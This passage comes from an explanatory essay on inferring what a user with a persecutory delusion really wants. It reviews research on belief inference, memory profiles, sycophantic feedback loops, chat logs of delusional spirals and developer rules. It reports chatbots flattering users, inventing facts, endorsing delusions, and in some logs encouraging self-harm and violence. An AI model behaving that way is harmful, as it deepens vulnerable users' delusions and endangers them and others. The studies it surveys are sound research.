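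The method needs a model of what the person believes. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in this model cause only small errors in the inferred values, so long as the feedback contains enough information to determine those values. Feedback often lacks this information. For example, if two outcomes always look the same to the person, their feedback reveals only an average of how much they like each one. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, accounting for the person's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

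Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs vary enough from one observation to another. A fixed delusion makes such variation less likely. At home, Daniel thinks all tap water contains poison, so his feedback there can't show whether he dislikes poison or tap water itself. The system never learns how he would rate tap water he believed was safe, which is the information an idealizer most needs.

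Another approach is to ask for feedback after the person has seen how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from simulated customers. When customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training but their purchases got worse. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the screen resolution a customer needed. When customers first saw a simulated outcome of their purchase, both their satisfaction and the quality of their purchases improved. A study with human participants also favoured showing the outcome before asking for feedback.

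Hindsight helps a shopper who can see that he bought the wrong television. It would help Daniel less, because if he moved house on a chatbot's advice, he might feel relieved and give the advice the top rating. The researchers could show him a simulation in which he stays and remains healthy, but this would help only if he believed it, and he might decide that the simulation had left out a slow poison.

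### Inferring beliefs from words

A system could tell the two Daniels apart more easily by reading what they write. The first would search for "neighbour poisoning water", while the second might look up contamination statistics. Language models can interpret such clues without a researcher listing every possible belief in advance.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that infers what users want from their web browsing. For each action, a language model writes several one-sentence guesses about the belief behind it. It then picks the combination of guesses that best fits the whole session. If Daniel bought bottled water, the model might guess that he dislikes the taste of chlorine. If he also bought security cameras and read about toxicology, a fear of poisoning would fit better.

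*Where and What* (2026) applies a similar idea to shopping conversations. Its system tracks a customer's changing beliefs and preferences while estimating which item they want. A language model compares how likely the customer's words would be if they liked an item and if they didn't. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studies models trained to imitate an ideal assistant that uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of a traveller's preferences after each flight they choose.

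The flight task holds the traveller's preferences constant. That is reasonable for someone booking a few flights, but Daniel's preferences may have changed when he became ill and may change again if he recovers. A system that assumed they were constant would average what he wanted at different times. None of these systems was designed to separate a delusion from a value, though *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* does consider several explanations before choosing one.

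A system would also have to recognise that the user's belief is a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested six language models in conversations with simulated users based on real reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. The models were less likely to confirm delusional beliefs when they were asked to assess whether the user had any and then decide how to reply. But the models most likely to go along with delusions were also unreliable at detecting them.

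The simulated users believed that an AI was conscious, had become emotionally dependent on one, or thought they had a spiritual mission. Daniel's belief is more ordinary, because neighbours do sometimes harm each other. The psychiatrists in Valparaíso were less certain about plausible delusions than about impossible ones, and language models may well have the same difficulty. A model that reads only Daniel's messages also can't test his water.

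Some researchers want systems to ask people what they value instead of guessing. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model helps users reflect on their values in conversation, and their answers guide an AI system. The paper cites earlier research in which people stated more stable preferences after thinking about trade-offs. But a stable preference might be misleading in Daniel's case. If the model asked why the campaign mattered to him, he might give a thoughtful answer about protecting his street, and the system would record a considered value that still depended on his belief in the plot.

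*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and that it is unclear which level should have authority. Daniel, for example, wants bottled water today, would like to be less afraid, and hopes to expose the plot eventually. The paper adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, so a system can't simply discover preferences they already had.

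*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects treating human preferences as the foundation of alignment. It opposes "preference matching", its term for the view that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Daniel's case supports some of this criticism, because even a perfect record of his preferences wouldn't show which ones a good assistant should act on. But an assistant that ignored his preferences would need another way to decide whether he should live in his own house, so inferring preferences still seems necessary.

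### Predicting a patient's choice

Doctors face the same problem when a patient can't make a decision. Most people never write an advance directive, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and those who do often fail to anticipate the decision that eventually arises. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to predict what that patient would choose.

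Critics objected that such a prediction wouldn't rest on the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a personalised version, which would adapt a language model to an individual using material that person had produced. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, compares the result to a "digital psychological twin".

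The two designs would probably treat Daniel's delusion in opposite ways. The statistical model would compare him with other men of his age and background, few of whom think anyone is poisoning them. It would correct for the delusion mostly by leaving out what is distinctive about him. The personalised model would use far more information about Daniel, including his belief that someone is poisoning him.

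*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique, notes that the personalised model would learn from a patient's digital footprint, such as social media posts. Someone preoccupied with a delusion may write about little else. Suppose Daniel wrote 1,000 words a week for six years before he suspected his neighbours, and has written 5,000 words a week for the four years since. Then 77% of his text would come from the delusional period. A model trained on all of it might predict that he would refuse an operation because he believed the neighbours had bribed the surgeon.

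Supporters of these predictors want to recover the values patients held when they were last autonomous, much as Ontario's law relies on values they held while capable. To do this for Daniel, a developer would have to decide which of his writings to exclude. But he may lack capacity for one decision and have it for another, so there may be no single date on which he stopped being autonomous. The court that considered Edwin Sevels's earlier refusal of treatment faced a similar difficulty.

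Excluding everything since the delusion began would cause a different mistake, because Daniel might have become a vegetarian or lost his religious faith during those four years for reasons unrelated to the plot. The developer could instead remove only the passages that mention the neighbours, but the delusion may also have affected what Daniel wrote about hospitals, the police or his sister.

These are inferences about how such a predictor would work, since the personalised version is still a proposal. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours using digital tools to help patients choose rather than to infer what they would want. That approach would suit a patient who can say which of their past statements they still accept. Daniel could do this too, but for now he would probably still accept his statements about the plot.

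### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants with long-term memory already keep profiles of their users. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) explains that a typical memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones later, and adds them to what the model reads before it answers.

An AI assistant's memory system could build a user's profile partly from text written during psychosis. Suppose Daniel asks for a water filter and says his neighbours are poisoning him. The assistant recommends a filter but suggests that he test the water first. The memory system might save "User's neighbours are poisoning his water", which records the delusion as a fact. It might also save "User prefers bottled water", which leaves out the reason. Months later, when he asks whether to sell his house or what could be causing his stomach ache, the assistant may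 rely on either note.

The second note again confuses the first Daniel with the second, though it looks harmless. Once the system separates the preference from the belief behind it, nothing prompts it to reconsider the preference when the belief turns out to be false. A note such as "User buys bottled water because he thinks his tap water is poisoned" would be much easier to correct.

This example is hypothetical, but Bensal and colleagues found something similar with ordinary misconceptions. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view about science, medicine or morality, and then asked a model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the user's mistake suggested. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

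| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes misled the model more often than the full conversations did, especially on moral questions. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's misconception and lose the correction. On moral questions, Mem0's notes misled the model 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported the user's view in the earlier conversation, and 42.1% when it had criticised that view. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake. Someone with a fixed delusion is unlikely to make that admission, so the most effective correction would usually be missing.

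Other researchers have found related problems with how assistants use memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes assistants that accept a user's claim, write it into a profile and then rely on it in a later chat that has no access to the original conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants rely on a remembered belief when a task calls for factual evidence or newer information. *PersistBench* (2026) covers cases in which a stored opinion affects the response to a question that needs a neutral, factual answer. "Is my tap water safe?" could be such a question.

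Memory doesn't always have this effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally links memory profiles to more agreement with users, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is poor at building profiles. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, when users held a correct view, the stored notes often corrected models that had been wrong. If Daniel, once recovered, told his assistant that he had been ill, the same process might help it give him better advice.

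However, the old notes might remain. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal assistants had stored after a series of conversations. One of them, Hermes, kept outdated information in 27–47% of cases after the user had revised it. When the assistants saved suggestions that the user had never accepted, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information. So Daniel's profile could still contain the plot after he had stopped believing in it, along with plans he had never agreed to.

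There is much less direct evidence about psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who had long, highly personalised conversations with a chatbot, which treated his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. One case can't show whether stored information made his delusions worse. *Characterizing the spiral* proposes that chatbots may reinforce delusions by tailoring their answers to a user's ideas and history, but it does not establish that they do. The memory experiments tested ordinary mistakes rather than delusions, and Aquilina and colleagues used simulated users, so how often a real patient's profile preserves a delusion is still unknown.

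## What happens when an AI system feeds its reading back to the user

An assistant usually acts on its view of what Daniel wants, and Daniel sees the result. Suppose he asks which water filters remove poison. The assistant infers that he wants protection and recommends three, listing the toxins each one removes. Daniel takes the list as a sign that his worry is reasonable and asks about security cameras. Both questions suggest that he has dangerous neighbours, so the assistant's next answer fits that picture even better. Daniel treats the answers as outside evidence, even though they come mostly from what he told the assistant.

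An assistant that would agree with Daniel whether or not he was right gives him no evidence when it agrees, just as a laboratory controlled by plotters would give him none. AI systems tend to agree with their users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because companies train the systems on people's ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers they agree with.

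A small increase in confidence would change Daniel's decision, even though he is already 95% sure of the plot. His remaining doubt gives an appointment with a psychiatrist an expected gain of 5 units, which outweighs the 2 units he would lose by going. If the assistant raised his confidence to 99%, the expected gain would fall to 1 unit, and he would stay at home.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

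Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this loop. A user is unsure which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the hypotheses, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it.
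2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true hypothesis and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. Some of the time it reports whatever best supports what the user just said, and makes it up if necessary. The rest of the time it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

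The chatbot isn't designed to convince the user of anything, and it isn't told which hypothesis is true. In the first version of the model, she is naive, meaning she thinks the chatbot always picks its facts at random. Each report therefore multiplies her odds on the hypothesis it supports by 60/40, or 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, with users who started out 50% sure of a false hypothesis. They counted how many became at least 99% sure of it. Almost none did when the chatbot was impartial. Half did when it flattered them in every reply, because users tended to become convinced of whichever opinion they happened to state first. Even a chatbot that flattered users in only 10% of its replies misled significantly more of them than an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy rates of 50–70%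 in leading models of the time.

A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but at every level it misled fewer than one that invented facts to fit the user's opinion.

Making the chatbot tell the truth only partly solves the problem. In the next version of the model, the chatbot could report only real facts, but it still chose the one the user would like better. It misled fewer users, but sycophancy still had a significant effect even when only 10% of replies were flattering.

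Some arithmetic with the model's settings explains why. Suppose there is no plot, and Daniel says there is one. Only 40% of facts support a plot, but the chance that at least one of two facts does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A chatbot that always reports the more agreeable of two facts will support him 64% of the time without lying. If he says instead that the water is safe, it will support him 84% of the time. Whether the conversation helps him depends on how often he says each thing, and so on how sure he already is. Above the confidence levels in the table, an average reply makes a naive user *more* confident in the plot.

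| Share of replies meant to please | Chatbot that can make things up | Chatbot that reports only real facts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Daniel's 95% confidence is above all of these figures. The truthful chatbot does better in the simulations because it tends to correct people who are undecided, but it tends to strengthen a belief that someone already holds firmly. Daniel would pass 99% once he had received five more replies in favour of the plot than against it. But if the truthful chatbot flattered him in fewer than about 42% of its replies, the average reply would make him less confident, however sure he was.

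### How far rationality protects the user

Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who has been warned that the chatbot may flatter her but doesn't know how often. She estimates this from its replies as she learns about the question itself. Far fewer of these users ended up deluded. But when the chatbot flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies, it still misled significantly more of them than an impartial chatbot would. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that they learned to ignore it.

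When Chandra and colleagues combined the warning with the truthful chatbot, sycophancy still had a significant effect at rates of 20% and above. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, probably because a biased selection of real facts is harder to notice. Similarly, economists have shown that a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what he is doing.

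These results weaken but don't eliminate the hope that an ideally rational user would be safe. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her source, and most idealizers would want to correct that assumption too. If a user has the right model of the chatbot, including how likely each level of flattery is, a standard probability theorem limits the danger. If she starts at 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false hypothesis is at most 1 in 99. The limit is higher for a user who starts out more confident in the false hypothesis. Daniel's odds on the plot are already 19 to 1 and need to rise only about fivefold for him to be 99% sure, so his limit is about 19%.

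The informed user who decides that the chatbot is useless also goes back to her earlier beliefs. That does no harm if she was undecided. But if the warning taught Daniel to ignore a flattering chatbot, he would still be 95% sure of the plot, and the delusion would still influence what he wants.

Chandra and colleagues describe two real users whose delusions continued even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery.

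*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later model, in which the delusional and objective views are two stable states that a user can switch between. Strong and authentic evidence from outside the conversation can push the user back to the objective view. For Daniel, this might be a test result from a laboratory that he chose himself. But the result would have to seem authentic to him, and a chatbot that had spent months agreeing about the plot could make that less likely.

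Both models leave out a lot, including emotions, loneliness and any attempt by the chatbot to argue back. Chatbots can argue back, and in other experiments they have made people less confident in conspiracy theories. So whether the loop occurs depends on what the chatbot does when the user is wrong.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat records supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. Many of the users came from a support group, and some had appeared in the news. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as "endorses a delusion", and had a language model apply them. They checked a sample of 560 messages by hand and agreed with the model 78%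 of the time.

The paper gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience in all but one of the logs. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average.

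The chatbots responded inconsistently to danger. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. They encouraged it in either a third or 17% of cases; the paper gives both figures. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people there in return. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. Such responses are especially worrying for someone like Daniel, who may have come to hate his neighbours.

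*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same logs to examine whether the chatbots strengthened the delusions or merely repeated them. It tested whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot helped predict later delusional messages from the other, after accounting for what each had already said. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

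A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and lasted longer. The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their earlier endorsements raised the odds of another at least sevenfold, whereas users' own earlier messages had that large an effect on only 3% of what they wrote.

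People who want to idealize preferences usually treat consistency as an improvement, and so do many AI developers. In these logs, consistency seems to have kept the delusions going. If an assistant accepted Daniel's plot on Monday, staying consistent would mean accepting it on Tuesday, even if he had doubts by then.

But we can't tell from the logs what caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues point out that an unmeasured factor, such as lack of sleep or a developing illness, could have affected the conversations too. Settling the question would require an experiment that encouraged delusions in real people, which would be unethical. The labels also describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Because Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion, we can't estimate from the results how often such conversations happen, or how often a chatbot talks someone out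 of a delusion.

### Testing chatbots on a simulated user

Researchers can experiment safely by simulating the user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a troubled user who talked to ChatGPT for 20 turns. They tried 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics, with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran each combination through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use. Research assistants graded the resulting 56 conversations turn by turn.

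On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, such as flattery, escalation and treating a delusion as true. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user who was getting worse would need it.

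Some of GPT-4o's replies could help a user act on a delusion more effectively without making the user any surer of it. In a conversation about vaccines, it offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake official denial to go with it. If an assistant wrote Daniel a convincing dossier to replace his leaflets, he might put far more work into his campaign.

The audit also gives reasons to be careful with any single test. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times more often on the website than through the API. GPT-5, tested through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and the reverse in October. OpenAI has released newer models since, so these results don't describe what ChatGPT does now. The simulated user may also have behaved differently from a real one. In one conversation, it claimed to be in an ambulance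 and then at a hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 went along with it. The two human graders agreed only moderately.

### How many people are affected

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

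Some of those 560,000 people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, since people with psychotic illnesses use chatbots like everyone else. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. It also includes false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a condition is rare. Suppose 2 in 10,000 users had symptoms and OpenAI detected all of them, but also wrongly flagged 5 in 10,000. The total would be 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and fewer than a third of the flagged users would have had symptoms. But OpenAI may also have missed people whose delusions are plausible. Daniel's questions about filters and cameras, for example, might not look like signs of psychosis.

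Clinical evidence is still limited. Moore and colleagues mention a report by Pierre and colleagues on one patient, and a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large set of psychiatrists' notes. The review found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, and that people had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unrecorded, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

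One of the deaths closely resembles Daniel's situation. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive who believed his mother was poisoning him. ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed this belief. In August 2025 he killed his mother and then himself. We can't tell from one case whether he would have done so without the chatbot, but agreeing with a persecutory delusion can clearly endanger other people as well as the user.

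### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some researchers call these cases "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler think the name is a mistake. People use it for existing illnesses that get worse, for new episodes, and for behaviour that may not be psychotic, such as falling in love with a chatbot. A shared topic doesn't make these one disorder. The belief that your neighbours are spying on you, for example, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment.

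Delusions about technology date back at least to 1810, when a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. The subjects of delusions change with the times, but the kinds of delusion, such as persecution and grandeur, stay much the same.

Nielsen and Osler are also wary of the term "AI-induced psychosis", because it suggests a simple cause. They compare it to "job loss psychosis". If chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, they argue, we might expect many more cases by now, given how many people use them. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT triggered psychosis in one in 100,000 of its 800 million users, that would be 8,000 people, scattered across the world's hospitals under other diagnoses.

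They do see one advantage in the name, since it draws attention to what AI companies are doing. But the name may also stop people from seeking help, because they don't want to be called psychotic.

Nielsen and Osler also argue that researchers pay too much attention to beliefs. People ordinarily get their sense of what is real partly from others, who see the same world from a different position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot can seem like another person while mostly reflecting the user's own view. The user may then undergo what Nielsen and Osler call "existential drift", moving into a private world while still feeling in touch with a shared one. This can happen without psychosis or even a delusion.

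Daniel could drift in this way while his confidence in the plot stayed at 95%. He might stop mentioning the neighbours to his sister because he feels the assistant understands him better, and come to see nightly discussions of poison as normal. A calculation that tracks only his probabilities and utilities would miss these changes. Yet they could change what he wants, because he would have fewer people to share goals with and fewer chances to hear that his life had become strange.

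The idea is hard to test, and the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Nielsen and Osler may also underestimate how much resistance a chatbot can offer. A model has no life of its own to compare with Daniel's, but it can still tell him that an independent test would be a better guide than a bitter taste. Whether it does depends largely on its developer.

### What developers tell their models to do

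OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models should generally follow users' instructions, except in certain categories where this could cause harm. According to a summary of that month's changes by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the section on self-harm now covers delusions and mania, and models should acknowledge a user's feelings "without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs". A new section on keeping users connected to the wider world belongs to the highest level of rules, which users can't switch off, so Daniel couldn't tell ChatGPT to help him avoid everyone he knows. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Which filter removes the poison my neighbours put in my water?"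 contains such a premise.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, comes closer to the language of idealized preferences. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing, avoid flattering them, and avoid encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may endorse relying on Claude because they are happy never to learn how to write it.

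This standard works well for the programmer, because thinking longer is unlikely to change what he wants for a bad reason. It is harder to apply to Daniel. He would probably endorse relying on Claude every night to plan his campaign if he reflected while still believing in the plot, but probably not if he knew that the water was safe. Reflective endorsement therefore protects him only if he knows the facts when he reflects. OpenAI's rule avoids this problem because it applies to the belief itself, but it leaves the model to decide which beliefs are ungrounded.

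In results published by OpenAI, automated graders judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared 677 responses found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o. This is a much smaller improvement than the automated scores show, though the two comparisons involve different older models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so "behaved as intended" partly means following OpenAI's guidelines.

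Independent researchers have also found large differences between models. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examines how earlier conversation affects a model's responses to delusional beliefs. The safer models resisted reinforcing the delusions, and the paper argues that developers should now be expected to meet the same standard. A test that includes a long conversation history is more relevant to Daniel than one without any, since he would probably have been discussing the plot for months.

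### When the chatbot may be wrong about the user

A model that applies these rules too readily could treat sane people as ill. OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model gently but flatly denies that any aircraft can do this, which is safe because the belief can't be true. It also suggests ways to calm down and asks whether the user would talk to a friend or a doctor.

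Daniel's belief could be true, and a chatbot can't test his water. Suppose 1,000 people send it similar messages and one of them is being poisoned by a neighbor, which matches the probability of 0.001 used for Daniel. If the chatbot told all of them that nobody was poisoning them, it would be right 999 times, but the other person could die. It would do better to give advice that is useful in either case. Without deciding whether Daniel has a delusion, it could tell him that poisoning is very unlikely, suggest an independent test, and recommend that he see a doctor about the bitter taste and his poor sleep.

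More drastic measures need more certainty. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring whether crisis workers could review and join conversations that software has flagged. This might save lives, but someone who had told a chatbot about a private religious experience could find a stranger in the conversation. Mehta and colleagues warn that software is especially likely to misread religious, figurative and joking statements. Even in their logs, where every user had shown signs of delusion, human raters disagreed with about a third of the software's flags on user messages. Delusions are much rarer among ordinary users, so the share of false alarms would probably be much higher. Mehta and colleagues say that their method isn't suitable for diagnosis, screening or automatic restrictions on accounts.

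Harsanyi's distinction between withholding help and using coercion applies here too. A chatbot could decline to write Daniel's accusations against his neighbours and still help him with his taxes. Contacting his family without his permission would be harder to justify unless he seemed likely to hurt someone.

Other unusual beliefs call for less intervention. If the man who feels a communion with speaking trees told a chatbot about his walks, it could ask what he enjoys about the woods without agreeing that the trees speak. It would have no reason to send him to a crisis line unless he said, for example, that the trees had told him to stop eating.
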